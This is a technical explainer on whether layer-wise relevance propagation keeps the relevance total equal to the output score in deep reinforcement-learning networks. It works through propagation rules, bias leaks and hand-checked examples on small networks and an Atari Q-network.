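# Does layer-wise relevance propagation conserve the output score in deep reinforcement-learning policies?

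## What is being explained, and what would conservation mean?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It divides the output value among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer down, and continues until every input, such as each pixel of a game screen, has a share. These shares are called relevance. LRP's best-known claimed property is conservation, which means that the relevance of all the inputs adds up to the original output value. Researchers developed LRP for image classifiers and later applied it to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error to play games or steer robots. Whether conservation still holds there depends on what the networks compute.

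### States, actions and values

In a small example game, a ball falls down a grid one row per step, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom row by at most one column per step. The state is the positions of the ball and the paddle, and the actions are to move left, move right or stay. The reward is 10 points for a catch and −10 for a miss, and either one ends the game.

Suppose the ball will land in two steps, two columns to the left of the paddle. The paddle must move left on both steps to catch it. The learning program, or agent, tries to maximize the return, which is all the reward still to come, usually with later rewards counted for less. With a discount of 0.9 per step, 10 points that arrive on the second step are worth 9 points now.

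A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may be random. Suppose the policy moves left with probability 3/4 in this state and stays with probability 1/4, and always moves towards the ball on the final step. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy from then on. It is 9 for moving left and −9 for staying, since staying puts the ball out of reach. The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action, which is 3/4 × 9 + 1/4 × (−9) = 4.5. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines the advantage of an action as its Q-value minus the state value. Moving left therefore has an advantage of 4.5, and staying has an advantage of −13.5.

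Nobody can work out such values by hand for a real video game, so the agent has to learn them. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, does so by repeated small corrections. In the notation of Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount, s′ the next state and α a learning rate. Each estimate moves part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) puts a neural network in the place of a table of estimates. What comes out of it is a forecast in points, which makes it a different kind of number from the class scores of an image classifier.

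### The networks

The networks consist of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below:

aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ).

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and bₖ is neuron k's bias, a constant added regardless of the input. The product aⱼwⱼₖ is neuron j's contribution to neuron k. The ReLU, the most common activation function, sets negative sums to zero. Networks that take game screens as input begin with convolutional layers, which compute the same kind of sum over small patches of the image, using the same weights for every patch. The last layer normally has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative.

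The meaning of those outputs varies between agents. A Q-network has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. Other agents learn a policy directly. For a fixed list of actions, OpenAI describes a policy network that works much like a classifier. Its final layer gives one logit per action, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a robot, the outputs are motor commands, which are real numbers such as the force at each joint. The network commonly supplies the average command, and the agent adds random variation to it. Some agents combine these types. The A3C algorithm, for example, learns a policy and a state value together. When one observation does not show the whole state, designers often add a recurrent memory that carries information from step to step.

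### Dividing up the score

LRP begins with a starting score f(x), one chosen output of the network for the input x. In the falling-ball game this could be the Q-value of moving left. Write Rₖ for the relevance of neuron k, and Rⱼ←ₖ for the part of it that goes to neuron j in the layer below. Two requirements then fix what conservation means. Each neuron hands down exactly what it received, so Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ. Each neuron in the lower layer collects everything sent to it, so Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ. Summing over the lower layer and swapping the order of the sums gives

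Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σₖ Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Σₖ Rₖ.

The two layers hold the same total. The argument repeats for every pair of layers down to the input, with the result

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x).

A propagation rule, not this derivation, determines how large each part Rⱼ←ₖ should be. Most rules divide relevance roughly in proportion to the contributions.

The division is easy to follow in a single layer with no bias. Suppose a network computes the value of moving left from two inputs, a ball pixel and a wall pixel, both equal to 1, with weights 12 and −3. Its output is 9. Each input's natural share is its contribution to the output, 12 for the ball and −3 for the wall, and the shares sum to 9. If the wall's weight is −5 instead and the layer has a bias of 2, the output is still 9, but the shares are 12 and −5, which sum to 7. The missing 2 is the conservation gap, which is the starting score minus the sum of the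 input relevance. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues write the conservation property with an "approximately equal" sign and name biases as the reason.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They made conservation part of the definition: LRP is a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them qualifies. The idea of a conserved total is slightly older, since Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, point to an earlier conserving technique for hierarchical networks. The term LRP has since come to be used more loosely, and Samek and colleagues include rules under that name that deliberately lose some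 relevance to get cleaner maps. The name therefore no longer guarantees conservation, and one has to check the rule and the network.

### Why people want the total to hold

Conservation keeps each share in the units of the prediction. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), a study of networks that predict quantities instead of classes, recommends conserving methods for this reason. In a Q-network, a relevance of 12 on the ball then means 12 points of discounted future reward. Without conservation, the 12 could only be compared with the relevance of other pixels in the same heatmap.

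When the relevance of individual pixels adds up to the score f(x), one can divide the image into regions and sum the relevance in each. Montavon and colleagues point out that these regional totals also add up to f(x). Regions such as "the paddle" or "the ball" mean more to a human reader than single pixels do. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base their whole analysis on such totals. They sum the relevance of all pixels in each game object, average the result over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and follow the resulting profile through training. They do this for agents trained with four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on four Atari games, including Pong and Breakout.

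If relevance is conserved, scores from two different screens are in the same units within one Q-network. Scores from a DQN and a PPO agent may not be, because the DQN outputs returns and the PPO policy outputs logits. The proportion of relevance that each object receives is still comparable, and Beylier and colleagues express each object's importance relative to the others.

The main alternatives to LRP, gradient maps and perturbation maps, do not divide the output score among the pixels. A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, so it describes the function's local slope, not its value. A perturbation map measures how much blurring or covering part of the image changes the output. This takes many runs of the network, and the changes need not sum to any particular value.

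For models of physical systems, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats sensitivity-based maps as better for finding where a system is unstable, and LRP as better for auditing which variables a trained model relies on. People who study game-playing agents mostly want the audit, to find out whether the agent tracks the ball or relies on the score display.

### What changes when the network plays a game

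Bach and colleagues had in mind a classifier whose score is above zero when the object is present and below zero when it is absent, with zero being the point of greatest uncertainty. For such a classifier, positive relevance is evidence for the object and negative relevance is evidence against it.

A Q-value has no such built-in interpretation. The −9 for staying put is a confident forecast of a miss, not a sign that something is absent. Whoever writes the reward function also chooses the zero point. If a catch earned 20 points and a miss earned none, the best moves would be the same, but moving left would have a value of 18 and staying a value of 0, so a conserving map for staying would have to sum to zero. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* describes the same difficulty for predicted quantities in general. It concludes that methods built for classification must be adapted, and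 that an explanation has to incorporate a reference value, the level against which the prediction is measured.

Relevance propagation also requires a choice of starting score. For image classifiers, the settled convention is to start from the predicted class's score before the softmax, as Samek and colleagues do. For an agent, the starting score may be a Q-value, a logit, a state value or the force on a joint, each with its own unit and zero point. Some agents compute a Q-value by adding the outputs of separate branches, and others average over a predicted distribution of returns, so it is not obvious which neuron counts as the output. The layers in between may include memory cells or attention, which the simple weighted sum above does not adequately describe.

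### Keeping the total and explaining the score

Shares that add up to the score do not necessarily explain it. In the paper that introduced the method, Bach and colleagues warn that a decomposition can satisfy conservation without being unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the two-pixel network, where the ball contributes 12 and the wall −3, this rule assigns 9 × 12/15 = 7.2 to the ball and 9 × 3/15 = 1.8 to the wall. The shares sum to 9, but the wall appears to have raised the forecast when it actually lowered it by 3 points. Assigning all 9 points to a pixel in the corner of the screen would also satisfy conservation.

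Less artificial methods can also misassign relevance, even when their shares sum to the output. Montavon and colleagues examined simple Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP whose shares sum exactly to the output in ReLU networks without biases. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, negative relevance made up 38% of the total, far more than the proportion of pixels that were actually evidence against the digit.

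To check conservation, one adds up the relevance map and compares the total with the starting score. Testing the explanation also requires changing the parts of the input that the map marks as relevant and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Reinforcement-learning studies have often omitted this test. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier review by Atrey and co-workers, which found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on such maps. Beylier and colleagues therefore pair relevance profiles with behavioural tests, such as changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout, because they consider a profile alone insufficient to establish that the policy uses a feature.

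## When does relevance propagation keep the total exactly?

Relevance propagation keeps the total exactly when every neuron passes on all the relevance it holds. A rule can do this by dividing each neuron's relevance into fractions that sum to one, but several standard rules lose relevance, some by design, and one popular setting creates it. The rules that keep the total distribute it differently among the inputs.

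### Messages and leaks

Call Rⱼ←ₖ the message from neuron k to neuron j. Conservation, as derived above, requires the messages that leave each neuron k to sum to Rₖ. To see what happens when they do not, define the leak at neuron k as the difference,

λₖ = Rₖ − Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ.

Each layer's total then equals the total of the layer above, minus the leaks in the layer above. Starting from f(x) at the output and repeating this step down to the input gives

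f(x) − Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σₖ λₖ,

where k runs over every neuron above the input. The left side is the conservation gap, so the gap is simply the sum of all the leaks. If no neuron leaks, the gap is zero. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this with Kirchhoff's first law, by which the current flowing into a junction of wires equals the current flowing out.

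A heatmap can sum to the Q-value even when no layer conserves relevance, because a loss in one layer can cancel a gain in another.

### The rules

A propagation rule sets the fraction of Rₖ that each message carries. Neuron j contributes cⱼ = aⱼwⱼₖ to neuron k, which has bias b. Let cⱼ⁺ = max(cⱼ, 0) and cⱼ⁻ = max(−cⱼ, 0), and let P and N be their sums over j. The weighted sum of neuron k is then z = P − N + b.

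| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ sent to neuron j | Sum of the fractions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | cⱼ / z | 1 − b/z |
| LRP-ε | cⱼ / (z ± ε) | (z − b) / (z ± ε) |
| LRP-γ | (cⱼ + γcⱼ⁺) / (P + γP − N) | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, with α − β = 1 | αcⱼ⁺/P − βcⱼ⁻/N | 1, but α if N = 0 and −β if P = 0 |
| z⁺ | cⱼ⁺ / P | 1, but 0 if P = 0 |
| w² | wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² | 1 |
| Bounded input (zᴮ) | qⱼ / Σᵢ qᵢ | 1, but 0 if every qᵢ = 0 |

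In LRP-ε, the small constant ε takes the sign of z, which pushes the denominator away from zero. In the bounded-input rule, lⱼ and hⱼ are the lowest and highest values that input j can take, and qⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ)·max(0, wⱼₖ) + (xⱼ − hⱼ)·min(0, wⱼₖ). This rule applies only to the first layer, where the inputs are pixels with a known range. The entry for LRP-γ assumes activations that are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU.

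Bach and colleagues proposed the epsilon and alpha-beta rules along with the method. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced the z⁺, w² and bounded-input rules in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The gamma rule is from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview that also explains how to choose a different rule for each layer. A mixture of rules needs no separate theory, because the gap is still the sum of the relevance lost at each layer.

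### Where relevance is lost

Under LRP-0, only the bias changes the total relevance. Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron in the layer below, with a constant activation of 1. It receives the fraction b/z of Rₖ, which stays there because the bias has no neurons beneath it. A negative bias receives a negative fraction, so the real neurons together receive more than Rₖ. For example, with z = 2 and b = −1, they receive 1.5Rₖ.

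Dividing by the sum of the contributions alone, z − b, avoids this leak because the fractions then sum to one whatever the bias. But when that sum is close to zero, the messages can become very large. Suppose a neuron has contributions 5 and −4.9 and a bias of 1, so its activation is 1.1, and suppose its relevance is also 1.1. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 sends down 5 and −4.9 and leaves 1 with the bias. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.1 and the messages are 55 and −53.9, which sum to 1.1, as conservation requires, but are useless as an explanation.

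Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write LRP-0 in this form, without the bias, and identify small denominators as its main defect. They applied it to a three-layer digit classifier with 91% validation accuracy and to VGG16, a deep image classifier, and got maps that did not represent what mattered in the image. At least part of this problem comes from leaving out the bias. In a ReLU network, an active neuron's activation equals z, so when the denominator is also z, a small z in the denominator cancels with the same factor in the relevance.

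LRP-ε keeps denominators from getting too small, but loses some relevance as a result. For a neuron without a bias and with ε = 0.1, a weighted sum of 2 passes on 95% of the relevance, and a weighted sum of 0.1 passes on half. The loss therefore occurs mainly at neurons whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel, and Arras and colleagues attribute this absorption to the stabilizer ε. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used a larger constant, ε = 1, in the fully connected layers, where a neuron with a weighted sum of 1 and no bias would lose half its relevance. Since ε has the same units as the activations, the same setting absorbs more relevance in a network with smaller activations.

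The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions and keeps the total as long as each neuron with relevance has at least one. A neuron with a single contribution of −1 and a bias of 3 has an activation of 2 but no positive contribution to receive its relevance. The formula gives 0/0, and software that adds a small constant to the denominator turns this into zero, so the neuron's relevance is lost. Montavon and colleagues proved that z⁺ conserves relevance in a one-layer ReLU network whose biases are all zero or negative. Under that condition, a neuron without positive contributions is inactive and has no relevance. The bounded-input rule also keeps the total under this condition. The w² rule does not use activations, so it fails only if all of a neuron's incoming weights are zero.

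### Where relevance appears from nowhere

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive group by α and the negative group by β. The condition α − β = 1 is supposed to keep the total. Papers write this same rule in different ways. Nyiri and Gibaru use α + β = 1 with a negative β, and others replace α with 1 + β.

The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only when a neuron has both positive and negative contributions. For example, suppose a neuron has contributions 3 and 1, no bias, and relevance 4. Under the common setting α = 2, β = 1, the rule assigns 2 × 3/4 × 4 = 6 to one lower-layer neuron and 2 × 1/4 × 4 = 2 to the other. There are no negative contributions to offset these, so the total doubles from 4 to 8. If several layers contain such neurons, the doubling compounds.

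*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) counts the bias as a member of its group. This conserves the total when the bias's share is included, but the inputs can still receive too much relevance. With a bias of −1, the same neuron has an activation of 3. If its relevance is also 3, the bias gets −3 and the inputs get 6, still twice the neuron's relevance.

A Q-network's output neuron can have a negative value, and rules that favour positive contributions can then assign relevance with the wrong sign. Suppose a Q-value of −9 is the sum of a contribution of 3 and a contribution of −12. LRP-0 returns 3 and −12. The z⁺ rule assigns the whole −9 to the neuron that raised the value. LRP-γ with γ = 4 has a denominator of 15 − 12 = 3, so it assigns 15/3 × (−9) = −45 to the neuron that raised the value and −12/3 × (−9) = 36 to the one that lowered it. In all three cases the relevances sum to −9, but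 at γ = 3 the denominator of LRP-γ is zero and the relevances are undefined.

In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) state the missing requirement that every neuron's modified contributions sum to a positive number. They require the same of the starting scores. A single negative Q-value violates this condition, which suggests using LRP-0 or LRP-ε for the last layer of a Q-network and keeping the asymmetric rules for the layers with ReLUs. Hidden neurons can also violate the condition when a large positive bias keeps them active despite mostly negative contributions.

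### LRP-0 is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator amounts to a much simpler calculation. Suppose the relevance of each neuron k in some layer equals aₖgₖ, where gₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to that neuron's activation. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. For the layer below, LRP-0 gives

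Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) aₖgₖ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ = aⱼ ∂f/∂aⱼ.

The second step uses the fact that aₖ = zₖ for an active neuron. Inactive neurons drop out of the sums, since they have no relevance and pass no gradient. The last step is the chain rule. Repeating the argument down to the input gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ,

which is the gradient map multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the image. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace the observation to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and co-workers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the corresponding result for LRP-ε on ReLU networks without biases. With biases, the result depends on keeping them in the denominators, and with LRP-ε it is exact only as ε goes to zero.

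The same calculation gives the leak. The relevance trapped in the bias of neuron k is (bₖ/zₖ)aₖgₖ = bₖgₖ, and for an active neuron gₖ is also the derivative of f with respect to the bias. Adding up the leaks gives the whole conservation gap:

f(x) − Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ.

This formula also follows from the fact that doubling every input and every bias doubles all the activations and the output. By Euler's theorem, a function with this property equals the sum of each variable times its derivative. The sum here consists of the input terms and the bias terms.

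If a Q-network built from these layers has no biases, the gap is zero for every screen, even when the Q-value is negative. With biases, the gap varies from screen to screen although the biases are fixed, because the derivatives depend on which neurons are active. One ordinary backward pass computes all the derivatives, so a researcher can report the exact gap with almost no extra computation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

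Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one Q-value:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)
Q = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

For the input x = (1, 2), h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and Q = 4 − 1 + 1 = 4.

LRP-0 starts at the output, where the contributions are 4 from h₁, −1 from h₂ and 1 from the bias. They sum to the starting score of 4, so each one's relevance equals its contribution. Neuron h₁ therefore has a relevance of 4. Its contributions are 1 from x₁, 2 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, which sum to 2. Its relevance is twice that sum, so doubling each contribution gives the messages 2, 4 and −2. Neuron h₂ has a relevance of −1. Its contributions are 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1, so multiplying each by −1 gives the messages −2 and 1.

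The first input receives a relevance of 2 − 2 = 0 and the second receives 4 + 1 = 5, so the input relevance sums to 5, one more than the Q-value. The biases receive the remaining −1, made up of 1 at the output and −2 at h₁. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same relevances. The derivative of Q with respect to x₁ is 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so the first input's relevance is 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, which gives 5 when multiplied by the input value of 2.

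With the biases left out, the z⁺ rule gives all 4 points to h₁ at the output because h₂ contributes negatively. It then divides them between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, so x₁ gets 1.33 and x₂ gets 2.67, which sum to exactly 4. The table below gives the results of the other rules.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Where the rest is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 in the biases |
| LRP-0, biases left out | −0.89 | 4.89 | 4 | none |
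| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.27 | 2.53 | 2.80 | −0.27 in the biases, 1.47 absorbed by ε |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1, biases left out | 0.76 | 3.24 | 4 | none |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, biases left out | −2.67 | 14.67 | 12 | 8 created at h₁ |
| z⁺, biases left out | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | none |
| z⁺ at the output, then w² | 2 | 2 | 4 | none |

Four rules keep the total, but they assign the first input, x₁, relevance scores of −0.89, 0.76, 1.33 and 2. Conservation therefore does not determine whether x₁ raised or lowered the forecast.

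LRP-0 gives x₁ zero relevance, which matches its zero gradient, but does not keep the total. The z⁺ rule keeps the total but assigns x₁ a third of the Q-value, although a small change in x₁ has no effect on Q. Increasing x₁ raises both hidden neurons, and their effects on Q cancel. The z⁺ rule ignores the path through h₂, so it does not account for the cancellation. Still, the relevance it assigns to x₁ is not plainly wrong, because setting x₁ to 0 switches h₂ off and lowers h₁ to 1, which reduces Q from 4 to 3. LRP-0 does not show this effect of removing x₁.

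### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation leaves the choice of rule open, so researchers looked for a principle that would settle it. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which derives the rules from a standard approximation in calculus. Near a reference point x̃, a smooth function is roughly its value at x̃ plus its slope times the distance from x̃. If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term disappears and the rest is already a sum over inputs:

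f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each term becomes the relevance of one input. The root point serves as a neutral image, similar to the original but without what the network detected.

The expansion works badly when applied to a whole network, because a suitable root is hard to find and the terms that the approximation drops can be large. When Montavon and colleagues tried it on a digit detector, using the nearest root they could find, much of the relevance disappeared. They instead apply the expansion to one neuron at a time, treating its relevance as a function of the layer below.

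For a single active ReLU neuron the calculation is exact, because the function is a straight slope between the input and the point where the neuron switches off. Start at x and move along some direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. The distance to that root is x − x̃ = v · z / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, and multiplying each component by its weight gives

Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ) · R.

The fractions sum to one for any usable direction, so conservation follows from choosing a root, a point where the relevance is zero. The bias has no share of its own because it only affects where the root lies.

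Each direction v gives a different rule. Moving along the weights (v = w) reaches the nearest root and gives the w² rule. Shrinking all the inputs towards zero (v = x) gives LRP-0 without the bias. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights gives the z⁺ rule, and moving each pixel towards its darkest or brightest allowed value gives the bounded-input rule.

The choice of root changes the shares for neuron h₁ from the example, which has weights (1, 1), bias −1 and input (1, 2). Shrinking both inputs by the same factor leads to the root (1/3, 2/3). The inputs fall by 2/3 and 4/3, which are the shares that z⁺ assigns them of the neuron's activation of 2. Moving along the weights instead leads to the root (0, 1), and the shares are 1 and 1.

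Extending the method beyond one layer requires an assumption, because a hidden neuron's relevance depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues treat this relevance as the neuron's activation times a positive, roughly constant factor. They can then reuse the one-layer rules throughout a deep network, with the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first.

Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the total in tests on two digit networks, one with a single layer and one with two. The networks were trained to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 appeared beside a distracting digit, and 0 otherwise. In both, the summed pixel relevance matched the output, as the proofs predicted for the one-layer network. That network's biases were kept at or below zero during training, as the theory requires. The large image classifiers CaffeNet and GoogLeNet have positive biases, which were added to the denominators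 of the propagation rule as extra neurons. These neurons receive relevance that then doesn't reach the pixels, so exact conservation no longer holds for the pixels alone.

The framework also assumes that the output is never negative and, in its strictest notion of correctness, that relevance isn't either. This suits an object detector, but a Q-value of zero may mean that a likely reward and a likely penalty cancel out. A relevance map that has no negative values and sums to zero must be zero everywhere, so it cannot show forecasts of 10 and −10 points.

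### The dispute over root points

Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory and concluded that it does not support the claims that later work based on it. A ReLU network consists of many linear regions, each with a constant gradient. The first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root may lie. The regions can also be very small, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

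Nothing in the propagation rules keeps the root points inside the input's linear region. To measure how often they fall outside it, Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases, and compared the gradient at each of 1,000 inputs with the gradient at its root points. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases, where the theory requires 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the root produced the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. None of the four rules they tried reached 100%. A small, untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but these results don't show how often roots fall outside the region in a trained agent.

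Their more general objection is that the theory leaves the choice of roots too free, and "[a] theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient". If the roots do not move when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, which is gradient times input again when the root is zero. If the roots do move, the relevance also depends on how they move, which the theory does not restrict. One can then choose roots that produce almost any heatmap.

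The z⁺ rule still conserves the total, because its fractions sum to one whether or not a root lies in the right region. But the criticism removes a reason to believe that z⁺ divides the total correctly while other conserving rules do not.

Sixt and Landgraf also explain a practical failure of z⁺. Because its fractions are never negative, their product over many layers quickly approaches one fixed pattern, scaled by the starting score. The map then has the right total but retains little other information about the output it is meant to explain. In the two-input network, for example, z⁺ divides the relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2 for any action whose positive value rises with h₁ and falls with h₂, however large the weights.

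### Recent work on rules and stabilizers

Newer work states more explicitly what a rule assumes and where the relevance goes. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the alpha-beta rule as a game between two players who move from the output towards the input. At each neuron, the current player picks a neuron in the layer below, with probabilities proportional to the contributions, and a negative contribution passes the turn to the opponent. An input's relevance is the starting score times the difference between the weight of the paths that end there on one player's turn and the weight of those that end there on the other's. The paper proves that this reproduces the alpha-beta rule for ReLU networks, which deep Taylor decomposition had justified only for α = 1, β = 0.

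In this game, a path can end early at a bias or at the constant ε, and the lost relevance belongs to the paths that never reach an input. Lowering the temperature concentrates the paths on the largest contributions. In the two-input network, with α = 1, β = 0 and no biases, halving the temperature squares the contributions before they are compared. The shares change from 1.33 and 2.67 to 0.8 and 3.2, but still sum to 4. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore adds a new family of conserving rules, and choosing among them requires evidence other than the total.

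Relevance propagation can use a stabilizer without losing any relevance. Xiong and colleagues add a small constant to every modified contribution, then divide by the new sum. Because the constant is in both the numerator and the denominator, the fractions still sum to exactly one. However, neurons that contributed nothing also receive a little relevance. Xiong and colleagues also rescale the starting score to 1, since they regard the absolute scale as unimportant for heatmaps and rankings. For a Q-network, multiplying by the original Q-value would convert the relevance back to units of reward.

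Nyiri and Gibaru instead give up the exact total. Their rule, R-LRP, multiplies each contribution by the relevance above it and divides by the number of incoming connections, which avoids small denominators in ordinary layers. They describe relevance as conserved up to a factor, but in their formula that factor includes each neuron's own weighted sum, so it differs between neurons and between inputs. The resulting scores can be used to rank the pixels of one screen, but they are no longer amounts of expected reward.

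An exact total can still be the sum of large positive and negative relevance values. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits on how large relevance can become. Their limits for the alpha-beta rule grow with depth but, unlike those for gradients and LRP-ε, do not depend on the size of the weights. For a starting score of 1 and t layers, positive relevance can reach at most 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ, and negative relevance at most 2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹ in magnitude. With β = 1 and five layers, these limits are 512 and 256. Keeping the sum at 1 does not prevent such growth, though real maps may stay far below these limits.

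The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests LRP settings on three image classifiers, using 1,000 test images. It removes the most relevant parts of each image first and records how the prediction changes. Relevance maps did worse when β was too high or γ too low, which gives negative relevance a larger role. A setting that works well for a classifier may work poorly for a Q-network, and vice versa.

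Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule as one of five choices that define an attribution method, and they ask researchers to report their choices with the results. For LRP on a Q-network, this means reporting the rule for each layer, the value of ε and whether the denominators include the biases. If researchers also report how much relevance the biases and ε absorb, readers can check that these amounts and the input relevance add up to the Q-value.

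## Does the total survive in a plain convolutional Q-network?

In a plain convolutional Q-network, the pixel relevance can add up to the Q-value exactly, but biases and the black background of many games often prevent it. The standard example is the Atari network in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, which used one architecture for 49 games. The network's input is the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers follow, with a ReLU after every layer except the last, which has one output per action. The network has no pooling, memory or normalisation, so every step is the weighted sum that the propagation rules assume.

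### From the Q-value down to the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied LRP to this network in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the first large LRP study of game-playing agents. The sizes below follow from the filters they list.

| Layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Positions that share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 × 20 × 20 = 12,800 | 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 | 400 |
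| Second convolution | 64 × 9 × 9 = 5,184 | 32 × 4 × 4 = 512 | 81 |
| Third convolution | 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 | 64 × 3 × 3 = 576 | 49 |
| First fully connected | 512 | 3,136 | 1 |
| Output | one per action | 512 | 1 |

Relevance propagation starts from the Q-value of one action. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, so a relevance of 1 stands for one discounted scoring event, however many points the game awards.

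Under LRP-0 with the biases in the denominators, every layer can lose relevance to its biases. The output layer loses an amount equal to the bias of the chosen action, which is the same on every screen. If training has put 5 points of a typical 15-point return into that bias, those 5 points never reach the pixels. In the convolutional layers, each filter applies the same bias at every position on the screen, and the losses at all those positions add up. Suppose a first-layer filter has a bias of 0.01 and is active at all 400 positions, and that each unit of activation raises the Q-value by 0.05. The filter's bias then absorbs 0.01 × 0.05 × 400 = 0.2 points.

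The z⁺ rule without biases prevents these losses of relevance. In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André work through the rule for the Atari network and conclude that the pixel relevance sums to the Q-value. As explained above, this holds only if every neuron with relevance has at least one positive contribution. A neuron in the middle of the network has hundreds of inputs, so at least one contribution will usually be positive. In the first layer, the condition can fail over large parts of the screen. The network receives black pixels as zeros, so all 256 contributions to a neuron over a black patch are zero. If the filter's bias is positive, the neuron is still active, but z⁺ cannot pass its relevance to any pixel.

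Huber and colleagues also propose a more selective rule for the convolutional layers, which sends all of a neuron's relevance to the input with the largest contribution. This keeps the total even when every contribution is negative, because one of them is still the largest. However, they return to the z⁺ rule for the last step down to the pixels, so relevance over black patches can disappear again.

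### The four frames

Every first-layer filter covers all four frames, so only the first-layer rule, applied last, divides relevance among them. The flat rule gives every input of a neuron an equal share, so each frame receives a quarter of the relevance and the four maps are identical. Under the w² rule, a frame's share of a neuron's relevance depends on the filter's squared weights for that frame. Those weights are fixed after training, so the share doesn't depend on what the frame shows.

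LRP-0 and z⁺ do use the pixel values. Suppose a filter has a weight of 3 for a pixel in the newest frame and −2 for the same pixel in the oldest, and the pixel is white (value 1) in both. The neuron's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP-0 assigns 3 to the newest frame and −2 to the oldest, while z⁺ assigns 1 and 0.

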